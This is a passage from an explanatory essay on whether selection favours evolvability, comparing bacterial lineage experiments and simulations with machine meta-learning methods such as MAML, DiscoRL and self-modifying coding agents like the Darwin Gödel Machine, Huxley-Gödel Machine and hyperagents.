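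The best mutation rate depends on when one measures success. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* simulates seven asexual lineages in a constant environment. All start with the worse version of a gene, and the better version raises fitness by 10%. Their rates of mutation between the two versions range from one in 100 to one in 100 million per generation. The lineage with the highest rate led by generation 100 because it produced the better version soonest. By about generation 1,000, the lineage with a rate of one in 1,000 had overtaken it, because fewer of its members mutated back to the worse version. Lineages with still lower rates then took the lead in turn. A high mutation rate can therefore spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation and later become a disadvantage.

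A higher mutation rate across the genome also does not increase the share of mutations that are likely to help. A stronger test of whether selection can favour evolvability is whether it can increase that share.

### Bacterial lineages that had to keep changing

Barnett and colleagues designed an experiment in which lineages could survive only by evolving back and forth between two states. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in glass tubes without shaking. Cells that overproduce cellulose form a mat at the surface. The mat favours mutants that make no cellulose, and these colonise it. Those mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours new mat-formers at the surface.

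Each lineage began with a single mat-forming type. After six days of growth, the team spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the type that doesn't form mats. If any appeared, one founded the next tube, and the lineage had three days to produce mat-formers again. Because each tube started from a single colony, the bacteria needed a new mutation to switch type. A lineage that failed to produce the required type went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it.

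The team ran four metapopulations, or groups of lineages, with eight lineages in each. Selection within a tube favoured whichever cells grew best there, while the replacement rule favoured lineages that could produce the next type in time. The outcomes differed considerably:

| Metapopulation | Genetic change | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of a DNA repair gene, with mutation rates across the genome up 300-fold | Descendants of one lineage took over |
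| B | A mutation-prone sequence in one gene, with no rise across the genome | Descendants of one lineage took over |
| C | Loss of a different DNA repair gene, with mutation rates across the genome up 350-fold | Descendants of one lineage took over |
| D | No lasting solution | Mass extinction at transition 48 |

Metapopulation B went through 80 transitions. (The article gives 720 days of growth, but stages of six and three days would add up to 360, so transitions may have averaged four or five days instead of nine.) The team sequenced 482 samples and identified 548 mutational events in 84 genes. Many different mutations could cause the same switch, and some left a lineage unable to switch back. One regulatory gene eventually accounted for 306 of 520 successful transitions. In 186 of these, the mutation added or removed copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC, near the start of the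 gene.

The sequence works as a switch because cells read a gene's protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters. Seven extra letters shift all the later groups, so the cell can no longer make a working protein. This protein normally breaks down a signal that turns on cellulose production, so a cell that loses it becomes a mat-former. Removing the extra copy restores the gene and turns cellulose production off. Three extra copies also restore the gene, because they add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

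Repeated sequences are prone to such changes. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands can separate and rejoin one repeat out of place, which adds or deletes a copy. This happens more often when there are more repeats. In bacteria with one extra copy, the way this gene was read changed about 150 times as often as in their recent ancestor, which had none. With five extra copies, it changed more than 10,000 times as often as in the original bacteria. Mutation rates elsewhere in the genome did not rise.

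Lineages that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next transition as lineages that had reached the same state by another mutation. The extinction rate per transition fell from 26% to 10% as changes in the repeat became common.

### How a delayed benefit accumulated

The gene's history undermines the assumption that a mutation for evolvability brings no immediate benefit. Before the successful lineage spread, 24 mutations had accumulated in or just upstream of the gene. They alternately impaired and restored its function, and each helped the cells that carried it at the time. Some restored function by increasing the gene's transcription, which eventually rose 30-fold. High transcription also makes the DNA more prone to slip, so these mutations had made the first duplication more likely.

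Cells that reached the same state by different mutations thus gained a similar immediate benefit but differed in their prospects at the next transition. Selection among cells produced these differences, and selection among lineages then acted on them. In this case, the adaptation for evolvability arose partly from by-products of selection among cells.

Selection among lineages also weakened as more of them survived the transitions. If 26% of lineages die at a transition, lineage selection supplies at most log₂(1/0.74), or about 0.43 bits, along any one line of descent. If 10% die, the limit is about 0.15 bits. Every lineage that expanded the repeat in the main experiment returned to a single copy at some point. Barnett and colleagues thought one reason was that large populations and long growth periods usually supplied the required mutation anyway.

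They therefore made the test harsher by cutting the population size by a factor of 30 and allowing only 24 hours for each switch. They started 32 lineages from bacteria with one extra copy. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the next day. Lineages that had expanded the repeat survived. After ten transitions, the lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

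The switch helped the bacteria adapt in other ways. During the six-day stage, 21% of the transitions caused by the repeat came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% of other transitions. Some of these mutations were beneficial, and two of them together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40%. The additional mutations were probably more common because bacteria that switch early have more time left to accumulate other improvements.

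### How far the result extends

Bacteria outside the laboratory have similar sequences called contingency loci, which are highly mutable stretches of DNA, often short repeats, in genes that affect how a bacterium interacts with its surroundings. In pathogens such as *Haemophilus influenzae* and *Neisseria meningitidis*, mutations at these loci give descendants a varied but limited range of states, which helps some of them survive the host's immune response. A population with ten two-state loci can produce 1,024 combinations, including some its ancestors never used. Barnett and colleagues suggest such combinations could help in new situations as well as familiar ones.

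Their own experiment mainly rewarded a return to familiar states. *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), the Max Planck Society's announcement of the result, quotes Rainey on how evolution can gain what appears to be foresight. The mechanism is closer to memory, since the mutable sequence helps only if the next challenge resembles earlier ones. The harsher regime and the additional mutations provide some evidence that it is more widely useful, but the required switch remained the same.

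The experimenters also set the deadlines, decided which colonies counted as successes, and replaced each extinct lineage with a copy of a surviving one. Without replacement, all four metapopulations would have died out early. At a 26% risk of extinction per transition, for example, fewer than one of eight lineages would remain on average after seven transitions. The experimenters did not select directly for mutation rates or repeated DNA, but their rule made a lineage's survival depend on what it could evolve into. This setup is closer to an engineer's explicit outer loop, such as one that selects agents based on their descendants, than to most natural conditions.

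Barnett and colleagues' experiment proves that lineage selection can build a specific mechanism for evolvability, though only one metapopulation in four evolved one. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) treats the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product, but Barnett and colleagues themselves call the selection regime "contrived". They expect conditions as strict as theirs to be uncommon in nature, except among pathogens that repeatedly face immune attack and pass through very small founding populations.

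### Winners that started behind

In the long-running *E. coli* experiment, nobody removed lineages for failing to adapt. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived frozen bacteria from generation 500 of one population. They knew from later samples which mutations had eventually taken over, so they could choose two "eventual winners" and two "eventual losers". All four were fitter than the original ancestor, but the winners were 6.3% less fit than the losers. If this gap had stayed the same, the winners would have disappeared within about 350 generations.

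The winners might simply have been lucky with their next mutations. To find out, the team started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let them evolve for 883 generations. The winners' first beneficial mutations raised fitness by an average of 1.8 percentage points more than the losers' did, but this still left the winners about 4.5% less fit. By the end, the winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average than the losers', although some of the losers' descendants were fitter than some of the winners'.

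Sequencing found 16 new mutations in four descendants of the winners and 15 in four descendants of the losers, so the difference did not come from a higher mutation rate. But mutations in a regulatory gene called *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. Adding a *spoT* mutation experimentally greatly helped a winner but had no significant effect on a loser. The losers had an earlier mutation in a gene that controls how tightly DNA is coiled, and it removed most or all of the *spoT* mutation's benefit.

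The same *spoT* mutation helped the original ancestor about as much as it helped bacteria with the winners' version of the coiling gene. The winners had kept a way to improve that the losers had lost. In this case second-order selection preserved some evolvability but did not build a new mechanism for it. Woods and colleagues expect similar cases wherever asexual populations are large enough for several beneficial mutations to accumulate in competing lineages before any one lineage takes over.

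Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, developed a mathematical theory of this kind of competition. A lineage in a large asexual population often needs several further mutations to win, so its chances depend partly on which ones are available. They found that a modest increase in the benefit of future mutations can improve a lineage's chances as much as a typical beneficial mutation does, whereas the mutation rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to have the same effect. In larger populations, selection can even favour a change that lowers present fitness by more than a typical beneficial mutation raises it, if the change improves later mutations enough.

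However, this kind of selection can also eliminate evolvability, because it depends only on the next few mutations that decide the competition. Ferrare and Good calculated that selection can favour even a complete dead end, a mutation that helps now but rules out any further improvement. Its immediate benefit needs to be only about 0.4 times the lead that the fittest individuals have over the average. If the fittest are 5% ahead, a dead end that gives a 2% advantage is already more likely to take over than a neutral mutation.

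### Evolvability without pressure to adapt

Evolvability may be able to increase without lineage deaths or competition. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) simulated organisms that occupy positions on a grid of niches, or ways of life. They measured each organism's evolvability as its inherited probability that a mutation will move it to a neighbouring niche. In their simplest model, the population size is fixed and reproduction is random.

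Over 3,000 generations, average evolvability across organisms did not rise, but it appeared to rise when averaged across niches, because the more evolvable organisms had spread into more niches. Suppose eight organisms with an evolvability of 0.1 share one niche, while two with 0.5 each occupy a separate niche. The average across organisms is 0.18, but the average across niches is about 0.37. A biologist who sampled one species from each niche could mistake this sorting for an increase in evolvability.

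A second version of the model produced a real increase in average evolvability across the whole population. Each organism left two offspring, but each niche had a limited capacity, so organisms that reached an empty niche could leave many more descendants than those in a full one. The more evolvable organisms reached empty niches more often, so they tended to leave more descendants, even though survival within a niche was random and no organism was better adapted than another. Lehman and Stanley would not expect an increase if all the niches were full at the start.

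Whether this counts as selection depends on the definition. Better-adapted organisms aren't favoured, but lineages that enter new niches multiply more than others, which resembles lineage selection. The result also concerns the capacity to vary in any way, while evolvability in the stricter sense requires useful variation. It could help explain why lineages that diversify widely are often variable, but not why their variation would suit a particular challenge.

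A different mechanism appears in simulations by Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*. Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to develop different traits in different environments. It is not evolvability, since it works without new mutations, but it raises the same problem when each individual meets only one environment. In the model, an organism develops a trait

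P = a + bC

where C is a cue from the environment, a is the inherited baseline and b is the degree of plasticity. Plasticity carries a cost, so a fixed trait that suits the current environment is always better in the short term.

Suppose a and b both start at zero, and the cue and the best trait value are both 2. A mutation that raises b by 0.1 moves the trait to 0.2, while one that raises a by 0.1 moves it only to 0.1. Selection can favour the increase in b immediately, as long as its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If the cue and the best value then both change to −2, the increase in b still helps, but an increase in a does harm. Over time, changes in a tend to cancel out while changes in b build up. In the models of gene networks, changes in gene activity similarly cancelled out while regulatory connections accumulated.

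The pace of environmental change determined the result. When the environment changed every generation, populations evolved the plasticity that worked best across all ten environments. When it changed every 4,000 generations on average, they had time to reach the best trait value and then lose the plasticity, which carried a fitness penalty. Plasticity was the better long-term strategy in both cases, so lineage selection should have favoured it each time. Rago and colleagues also found that plasticity could evolve when only one lineage existed at a time, which rules out lineage selection as the cause. They attribute this to the populations changing too slowly to become fully adapted to any one environment, much as a low learning rate stops a neural network from fitting its latest example too closely.

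Selection for a present benefit can also improve evolvability. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved a yellow fluorescent protein and then selected it for a new colour. Proteins that had first undergone strong selection folded better, which was useful from the beginning. Better folding also helped them tolerate mutations, so they evolved the new colour faster. Wagner proposes this kind of direct selection as an alternative to second-order selection.

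### Evidence from natural populations

These experiments and simulations show that evolvability can increase in several ways, but not how often each occurs in nature. Michael Desai raised this question about the *E. coli* result in Akst's *Evolvability, observed* (2011), saying that whether natural populations can select on differences in evolvability depends on many things biologists do not understand.

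Pathogens are the best organisms for testing lineage selection, because their generations are short and clinics often collect repeated samples from the same patient. Researchers could compare related lineages with long and short repeats at the same contingency locus and record which ones survive changes in the immune response or transmission to a new host. They would also need to compete the lineages under constant conditions, since a repeat might spread only because it improves growth now. Lineage selection predicts that lineages with long repeats will survive more changes in immune response or host, even when they have no immediate advantage.

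Comparing genes would help to distinguish adaptation from by-product. If mutable repeats result only from the chemistry of DNA, they should be about as common in any gene with a similar sequence and level of transcription. If selection maintains them for evolvability, they should be concentrated in genes whose best state keeps changing, and longer where it changes more often. If a repeat spread by hitchhiking, it should become common together with one successful mutation and shrink again once conditions stay constant.

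To estimate how common second-order selection is, researchers could apply the method of Woods and colleagues to many natural infections. They would revive early samples, identify the lineages that later took over, and measure their initial fitness and how well they adapt in repeated trials. They would then count how often the eventual winner began at a disadvantage but reliably overtook its rivals in the trials. The sample would have to include infections chosen before anyone knew the outcome, because a collection of striking reversals would exaggerate the frequency.

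Sexual species would need separate evidence. Partridge and Barton proposed looking for the yeast prion in stressful natural environments, and competing yeast with and without the relevant parts of Sup35 in both constant and changing conditions. An advantage that appeared only in changing conditions would support selection for evolvability. Such competitions are impractical for animals with long generations, so researchers would have to compare many related species to see whether the more evolvable lineages survived environmental changes more often. They would need to measure evolvability independently of how much each lineage had diversified. Otherwise, the sorting that Lehman and Stanley describe could produce the same pattern.

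## What machine meta-learning selects for

Natural selection does not have to favour evolvability, so biologists have to look for cases where it did. Engineers can score systems directly on their capacity to improve. Some do, but others score only current performance and still get systems that can improve.

### Performance after learning

MAML, the method of Finn and colleagues, scores starting parameters only by the error that remains after training.

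Natural selection also favors performance after learning in the lifetime mapping, since an animal's survival depends on how well it finds food once it has learned how. This is rare in the lineage mapping, because selection acts on current survival and reproduction.

A network can do well after a little training in two ways. Its starting parameters may be so sensitive that a small training step changes the network a lot. Alternatively, it may already contain features that suit many tasks, which leaves little to learn. Finn and colleagues mentioned both possibilities, and *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested which one explained MAML's success.

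Their network had four layers that extract features from an image and a final layer that assigns the image to one of five classes. The final layer has to change with each task, because its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "aeroplane" in the next. To test whether changes in the other four layers also helped, the team froze those layers while the network learned new tasks. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one labelled example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Guessing would give 20%. When no layers were frozen, the team compared each layer before and after learning on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The first four layers scored above 0.9, and the final layer scored below 0.5.

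A simpler version of MAML, whose inner loop changes only the final layer, reached 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tests. It ran faster than MAML and did about as well or better on several simulated robot tasks. Much of MAML's benefit therefore came from reusable features. The outer loop was still valuable, since networks trained on many tasks in the ordinary way, without separate adaptation to each, learned features worse than random ones.

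Any outer loop that scores only the end result rewards a system that had little left to learn just as much as one that learns quickly. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure the gain over the starting point or find out which part of the system produced that gain.

### Selecting for varied offspring

Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Evolvability ES*, selected for evolvability directly, but defined it as the variety of behaviour among an individual's mutants. Their algorithm starts with one neural network and makes thousands of copies with small random changes to the parameters. An ordinary evolution strategy would test the copies and move the parent towards those that scored best. Evolvability ES instead moves the parent in the direction that makes its mutants behave more differently from one another. One version maximises the variance

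J(θ) = Σⱼ E[(Bⱼ − μⱼ)²]

where Bⱼ is one measured aspect of a mutant's behaviour, such as how far left or right a robot ends up, and μⱼ is the average of that measure over all the mutants. Another version maximises entropy, which is highest when behaviours are spread evenly.

The simplest test used a genome with a single number x and the behaviour 5 sin(x/5) sin(20x), a fast wave whose height follows a slow one. Near x = 0 the slow wave is close to zero, so all mutants behave nearly alike. Near x = 7.9 the slow wave peaks, and a tiny change in x can move the behaviour anywhere between about −5 and 5. Both versions of the algorithm moved the genome to a peak of the slow wave.

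The method also worked on a network of 74,246 parameters that controlled a simulated two-legged runner. After training, about half of small random mutations made the robot run left and the other half right. On average, the mutants travelled 92% to 94% as far as those of an ordinary evolution strategy that rewarded running in only one direction. With a four-legged robot, mutations of a single network could make it travel in nearly every direction, 83% to 85% as far as with the ordinary strategy.

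Gajewski and colleagues compared their method with MAML on the two-legged robot. Given a direction to run in, their method tried 40 mutants and kept the best, while MAML adjusted its parameters with a training step. Over 12 runs, the entropy version travelled significantly further than MAML, and the variance version did about as well. They also mutated MAML's own solutions and found much less variety. A gradient step could reach good behaviour from MAML's parameters but random mutation mostly could not, so being improvable by one kind of change doesn't guarantee that a system is improvable by another.

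Scoring variety this way takes no more simulation than scoring fitness, because both scores come from the same trials. But someone has to choose which behaviour to measure. The researchers measured where the robots ended up, then tested whether the robots could adapt to new directions of travel. Varied offspring would help much less if nobody knew in advance which kind of variety would be useful.

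### Adaptable genomes from ordinary selection

Gajewski and colleagues consider indirect selection for evolvability more biologically plausible than direct selection. Frans and Witkowski tested indirect selection with an algorithm that scored only current fitness.

They explain the idea with two genomes, Red and Blue. Red is fitter, but half its offspring die of harmful mutations. Suppose Red produces three offspring for every two of Blue's. Red then has 1.5 surviving offspring for every 2 of Blue's, so after ten generations the ratio of Blue to Red has grown about 18-fold. This happens without foresight because the offspring inherit the gene that affects offspring, so its effects accumulate. But Blue must survive long enough for the difference to show, and it wouldn't if the algorithm kept only the fittest genome each generation.

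In a simulation with two numbers, X and R, more adaptable genomes simply mutated more widely. A harder test placed genomes on a grid where only certain evenly spaced squares had any fitness. Every ten generations, the program shuffled the fitness values among those squares. Each genome carried 16 numbers that set how likely its offspring were to land at each distance from its own square.

Population search produced genomes that placed many offspring at the parent's position and most of the others 9 to 10 units away, the distance to the neighbouring squares. The genomes had come to encode the layout of their world, even though they were never scored on how well they explored. When the program kept only one genome per generation, no meaningful pattern appeared. When the fitness values never changed, selection favoured genomes whose offspring stayed close to home, and these genomes later did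 badly in a world where good squares were rare.

The same approach had more mixed results on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a series of targets. After 50 generations on a new target, genomes from population search averaged a fitness of −2.97, where zero is perfect, while genomes evolved from scratch averaged −9.98. But the best genome evolved from scratch scored −2.24, compared with −2.96 for the best from population search. Frans and Witkowski suggest that population search had made mutations safer by switching off some mutations that the best solution needed. Selection for reliable offspring can therefore lower the fitness a lineage might eventually reach.

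### Searching for the learning rule

An outer loop can also change a system's learning rule. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to earn more of them. People normally write the equations for those adjustments. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that learned such a rule from toy environments alone. The rule then worked to some extent on Atari video games.

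Google DeepMind researchers scaled the idea up (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). Their learning rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that starts out random. Hundreds of agents run in parallel, each in its own environment, and use this network to update themselves. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform as a result and adjusts the network by gradient to improve their performance. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. After training, some of these predictions tracked useful things, such as upcoming large rewards.

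The first version of the DiscoRL learning rule was learned from 57 Atari games. The team then used it to train new agents in two other collections of games, which the search had not used. A second version was learned from all three collections, and the team tested both versions on further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks, and it performed better as the team added more environments to the search.

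Feature reuse of the kind found in MAML can't easily explain this. A new agent receives the rule, which carries information about how to learn, but not the knowledge of earlier agents. It may also have more parameters, see different images and choose from different actions. It is less clear that this kind of search is the best way to find such rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods.

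### Agents selected by their current score

Self-modifying agents are closer to biology because each version produces the next. A well-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs can't be found in practice, so the DGM tests its changes instead.

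The DGM begins with a fixed language model in a simple agent harness that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. An agent is more likely to be picked as a parent if it has a higher score and fewer working offspring.

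After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search had not used. With that model, the original harness solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

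Selecting agents by current score assumes that a better programmer will also be better at improving itself. This is reasonable for an agent that improves itself by programming. When the team kept the original agent as the editor, progress was good at first but soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better editors.

A low-scoring agent can still have better descendants. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a change made the agent worse than its parent, and a later descendant then outperformed everything before it. Keeping only improvements would have ended that lineage, much as the bacteria that eventually won in Woods and colleagues' experiment could have died out while they were behind. The DGM avoids this by giving every agent in the archive some chance of reproducing, but it has no method for identifying which low scorers are promising.

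### Selecting agents by their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tried to recognise them. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for lines with a common ancestor. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the score one can expect from the best member of its clade by the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every a′ in the clade of a

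Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expectation is needed because the search involves chance and is not yet over.

Nobody can observe this quantity while the search is running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and its two children pass 2 of 10 each, so the estimate for its clade is 10/30, or 0.33. Agent B passes 4 of 10 and its two children pass 5 and 6, so the estimate for its clade is 15/30, or 0.5. Selection by current score would favour A, while selection by clade would favour B.

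HGM chooses which agent reproduces partly at random. For each agent, it draws a number from a distribution that is centred near the estimate for the agent's clade and narrows as results accumulate. The agent with the highest draw reproduces, so clades with few results still have a chance even if their estimates are lower. A separate rule determines whether HGM creates a new agent or runs one more test on an existing one. This rule allows about N^0.6 agents after N tests, or roughly 55 after 800. Better agents receive more of the tests, so they count for more in the pooled average, which moves the estimate closer to the maximum in the definition.

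Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which both rely on benchmark scores. They first checked how well each method's ratings of agents correlated with the best score achieved by each agent's descendants. They excluded the branch containing the best descendant from HGM's estimate, so that the estimate didn't include the result it was meant to predict. The weighted correlations give more weight to ratings based on more tests.

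| | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted correlation with descendants' best score, SWE-bench sample | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| Same, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Weighted correlation, Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Same, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |
| Final score on the SWE-bench sample (start: 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score on Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
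| Processor hours for 800 tests, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

Current score predicted descendants' success poorly, with a correlation of 0.285, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. HGM's correlation was 0.778, which accounts for about 61%. Its advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller in the unweighted figures, so part of it comes from the clades with the most data.

The differences in final scores are modest. On the 60-task SWE-bench sample, HGM solved two more tasks than the DGM. It also used much less processor time, but some of that reduction came from running tests and modifications in parallel instead of from choosing better parents.

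A larger run gives better evidence that the agents had improved generally. In a run of 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, HGM raised a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried that agent on 207 related tasks not used in the search. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6%, or one task fewer, for a leading human-designed agent using the same language model.

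### The resemblance to lineage selection

HGM resembles lineage selection because an agent's chance of reproducing depends on how its whole line has performed. A mediocre agent with successful descendants can therefore have a better chance than a high scorer whose descendants fail. The replacement rule in Barnett and colleagues' bacterial experiment had a similar effect.

Sceptics of lineage selection argue that faster selection among individuals outweighs it. This objection doesn't apply to HGM, because its programmers designed it to choose parents by their clade's pooled test results. Pooling also reduces noise, since 800 tests spread across about 55 agents give each agent only around 15 results on average, while a clade may have hundreds.

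In nature, an ancestor is usually dead by the time its descendants show how successful its lineage is. HGM keeps every ancestor usable and can let it reproduce again. One good descendant therefore raises the chances that any of its ancestors will reproduce again, including some whose other offspring failed.

Wang and colleagues proved that anyone who knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses none of the budget, and that every modification uses the same amount of it. HGM only estimates clade metaproductivity from past descendants, so it can misjudge a line whose best changes are still to come. Clade metaproductivity also measures the level a line reaches, not how much it gains. An agent that scores 55% and never improves would rank above one whose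 descendants climb from 20% to 45%.

### Making the improver editable

In the DGM, each agent followed a fixed, human-written instruction on how to analyse its failures and propose a change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, or improver, which rewrites the program. Because the improver is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself.

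The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. Each agent's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of working offspring. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, while one that scores 0.3 gets 0.12. Once the better agent has four offspring, its weight falls to 0.10, and the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to reproduce.

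This formula doesn't directly reward a good improver, but an agent with a better improver tends to have better offspring, which inherit the improver and become parents more often. This is the indirect selection that Frans and Witkowski described, acting on program code.

The team ran each method five times and reported medians. One task was to predict whether machine learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. Over 100 rounds, hyperagents' median accuracy on papers kept out of the search rose from 0.0 to 0.710. With the original improver fixed, it stayed at 0.0. On a second task, writing reward functions for a simulated robot, hyperagents' median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, while agents with a fixed improver reached 0.213.

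The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much better the agents became at judging papers. The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. An agent that fixed the format and guessed at random would score about 0.5. A human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630, and a version of the DGM that the team had adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. The fixed improver was also very basic, since its only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

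Some of the changes hyperagents made to their improvers were general, such as recording scores across versions and keeping written notes. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, and that version 64 was better balanced. A later change produced a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers. In its next note, the hyperagent identified this as an overcorrection and proposed clearer grounds for rejection.

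### Measuring the ability to improve

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also devised a measure of the improver alone, called improvement@k, or imp@k. It starts with an improver and a task agent. The improver, which stays fixed, produces up to k new task agents from the first one and its descendants. A set of validation tasks identifies the best of them, and then

imp@k = the best new agent's test score − the first agent's test score

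Imp@k subtracts the starting score, so a system can't do well on it just by already being good at the task, as it could under MAML's objective.

The team measured imp@50 on grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task that the earlier runs had not included. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs and let its improver work for 50 rounds. They chose the hyperagents whose descendants had gained most on the earlier tasks, giving less credit for gains that came many generations later. The search had selected by current score, so this was the only step where the researchers selected directly for improvability.

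To find out which part of the hyperagent helped, they also transferred each part separately.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver, whereas Raghu and colleagues found that most of the benefit in MAML was already in the features. Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing on the new task, so people's advice about the earlier tasks did not transfer, although the hyperagents' record-keeping apparently did.

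The first grading agent also scored 0.0 because of its output format, while random guesses among the four possible grades would score 0.25. Part of the 0.630 therefore comes from fixing that format, which a bare improver failed to do in 50 rounds. The advantage shrank when the improvers could keep changing and the search ran for 200 rounds. Hyperagents from earlier runs then reached 0.640 and those starting fresh reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Earlier experience made improvement faster, but there is little evidence that it raised the final level.

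### A difference in frequency

Whether selection looks ahead does not depend on whether people designed the system.

| System | What selection depends on | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | Error after training | One or a few training steps |
| Evolvability ES | Variety among mutants | One round of mutation |
| DiscoRL | Performance of agents that use the rule | Part of an agent's training |
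| Frans and Witkowski's population search | Current fitness | Not at all |
| DGM and hyperagents | Current score and number of offspring | Not at all |
| HGM | Test results of the whole clade | As many generations as the clade has |
| Selection among individual organisms | Current survival and reproduction | Not at all |
| Barnett and colleagues' bacterial lineages | Producing the next required type | One transition |

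The DGM and hyperagents resemble ordinary natural selection in this respect, while HGM is closer to the bacterial lineages. Machine meta-learning and biological evolution therefore differ mainly in how often and how reliably they select for improvability, rather than in kind. Engineers can select for it at every outer step, whereas the conditions for lineage selection may be uncommon in nature.

One could object that computers, unlike organisms, can go back and change a starting point based on what came from it. MAML uses the result of training to change the initial parameters, and Evolvability ES uses the behaviour of mutants to move their parent. In a living population, the success of descendants can only make them more common, not alter their ancestor.

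This ability makes information about the future much easier to get, but it does not change what selection favours. Woods and colleagues did much the same when they replayed evolution from frozen bacteria. If they had then bred only from the ancestor whose descendants did best, they would have run an outer loop like HGM's. But each of their replays took hundreds of generations, while each of MAML's takes a few training steps.

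Looking further ahead is hard for machines too, because each outer step needs about 100 times as much computation if the inner loop runs for 1,000 training steps instead of 10. Frans and Witkowski point out that this has limited much of meta-learning to very short inner loops, and that settings that work well in the short term can do worse over longer periods. MAML can therefore favour parameters that improve quickly over five steps, even if others would be better after 5,000.

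## Whether learned results pass to the next generation

When an inner loop finishes, the outer loop can pass on its result, use only its score, or ignore both. Whether machines copy what they have learned while animals lose it at death depends on the machine and on how one maps machine learning onto biology.

In the lineage mapping, a population keeps the genes it gained through adaptation, while MAML discards its adapted parameters. MAML is closer to biology in the lifetime mapping, because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

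Models of evolution do not always pass on everything a real lineage would. Kounios and colleagues randomised gene activity at the start of each episode and kept only the regulatory connections. Their simulation therefore discarded adapted traits, as MAML discards adapted parameters, although a real lineage would normally inherit both the traits and the connections.

Researchers who design evolutionary algorithms have names for the main options for handling learned results, and *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) defines them precisely. Suppose a candidate solution is the string 1011, its score is the number of ones, and a short search for improvements turns it into 1111.

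| Scheme | Score used for selection | What offspring inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 3, for the original string | 1011 |
| Baldwinian | 4, for the improved string | 1011 |
| Lamarckian | 4, for the improved string | 1111 |

By these definitions, MAML and genetic evolution in animals that learn are both Baldwinian, or what Frank calls nonheritable learning.

### The barrier between body and germ line

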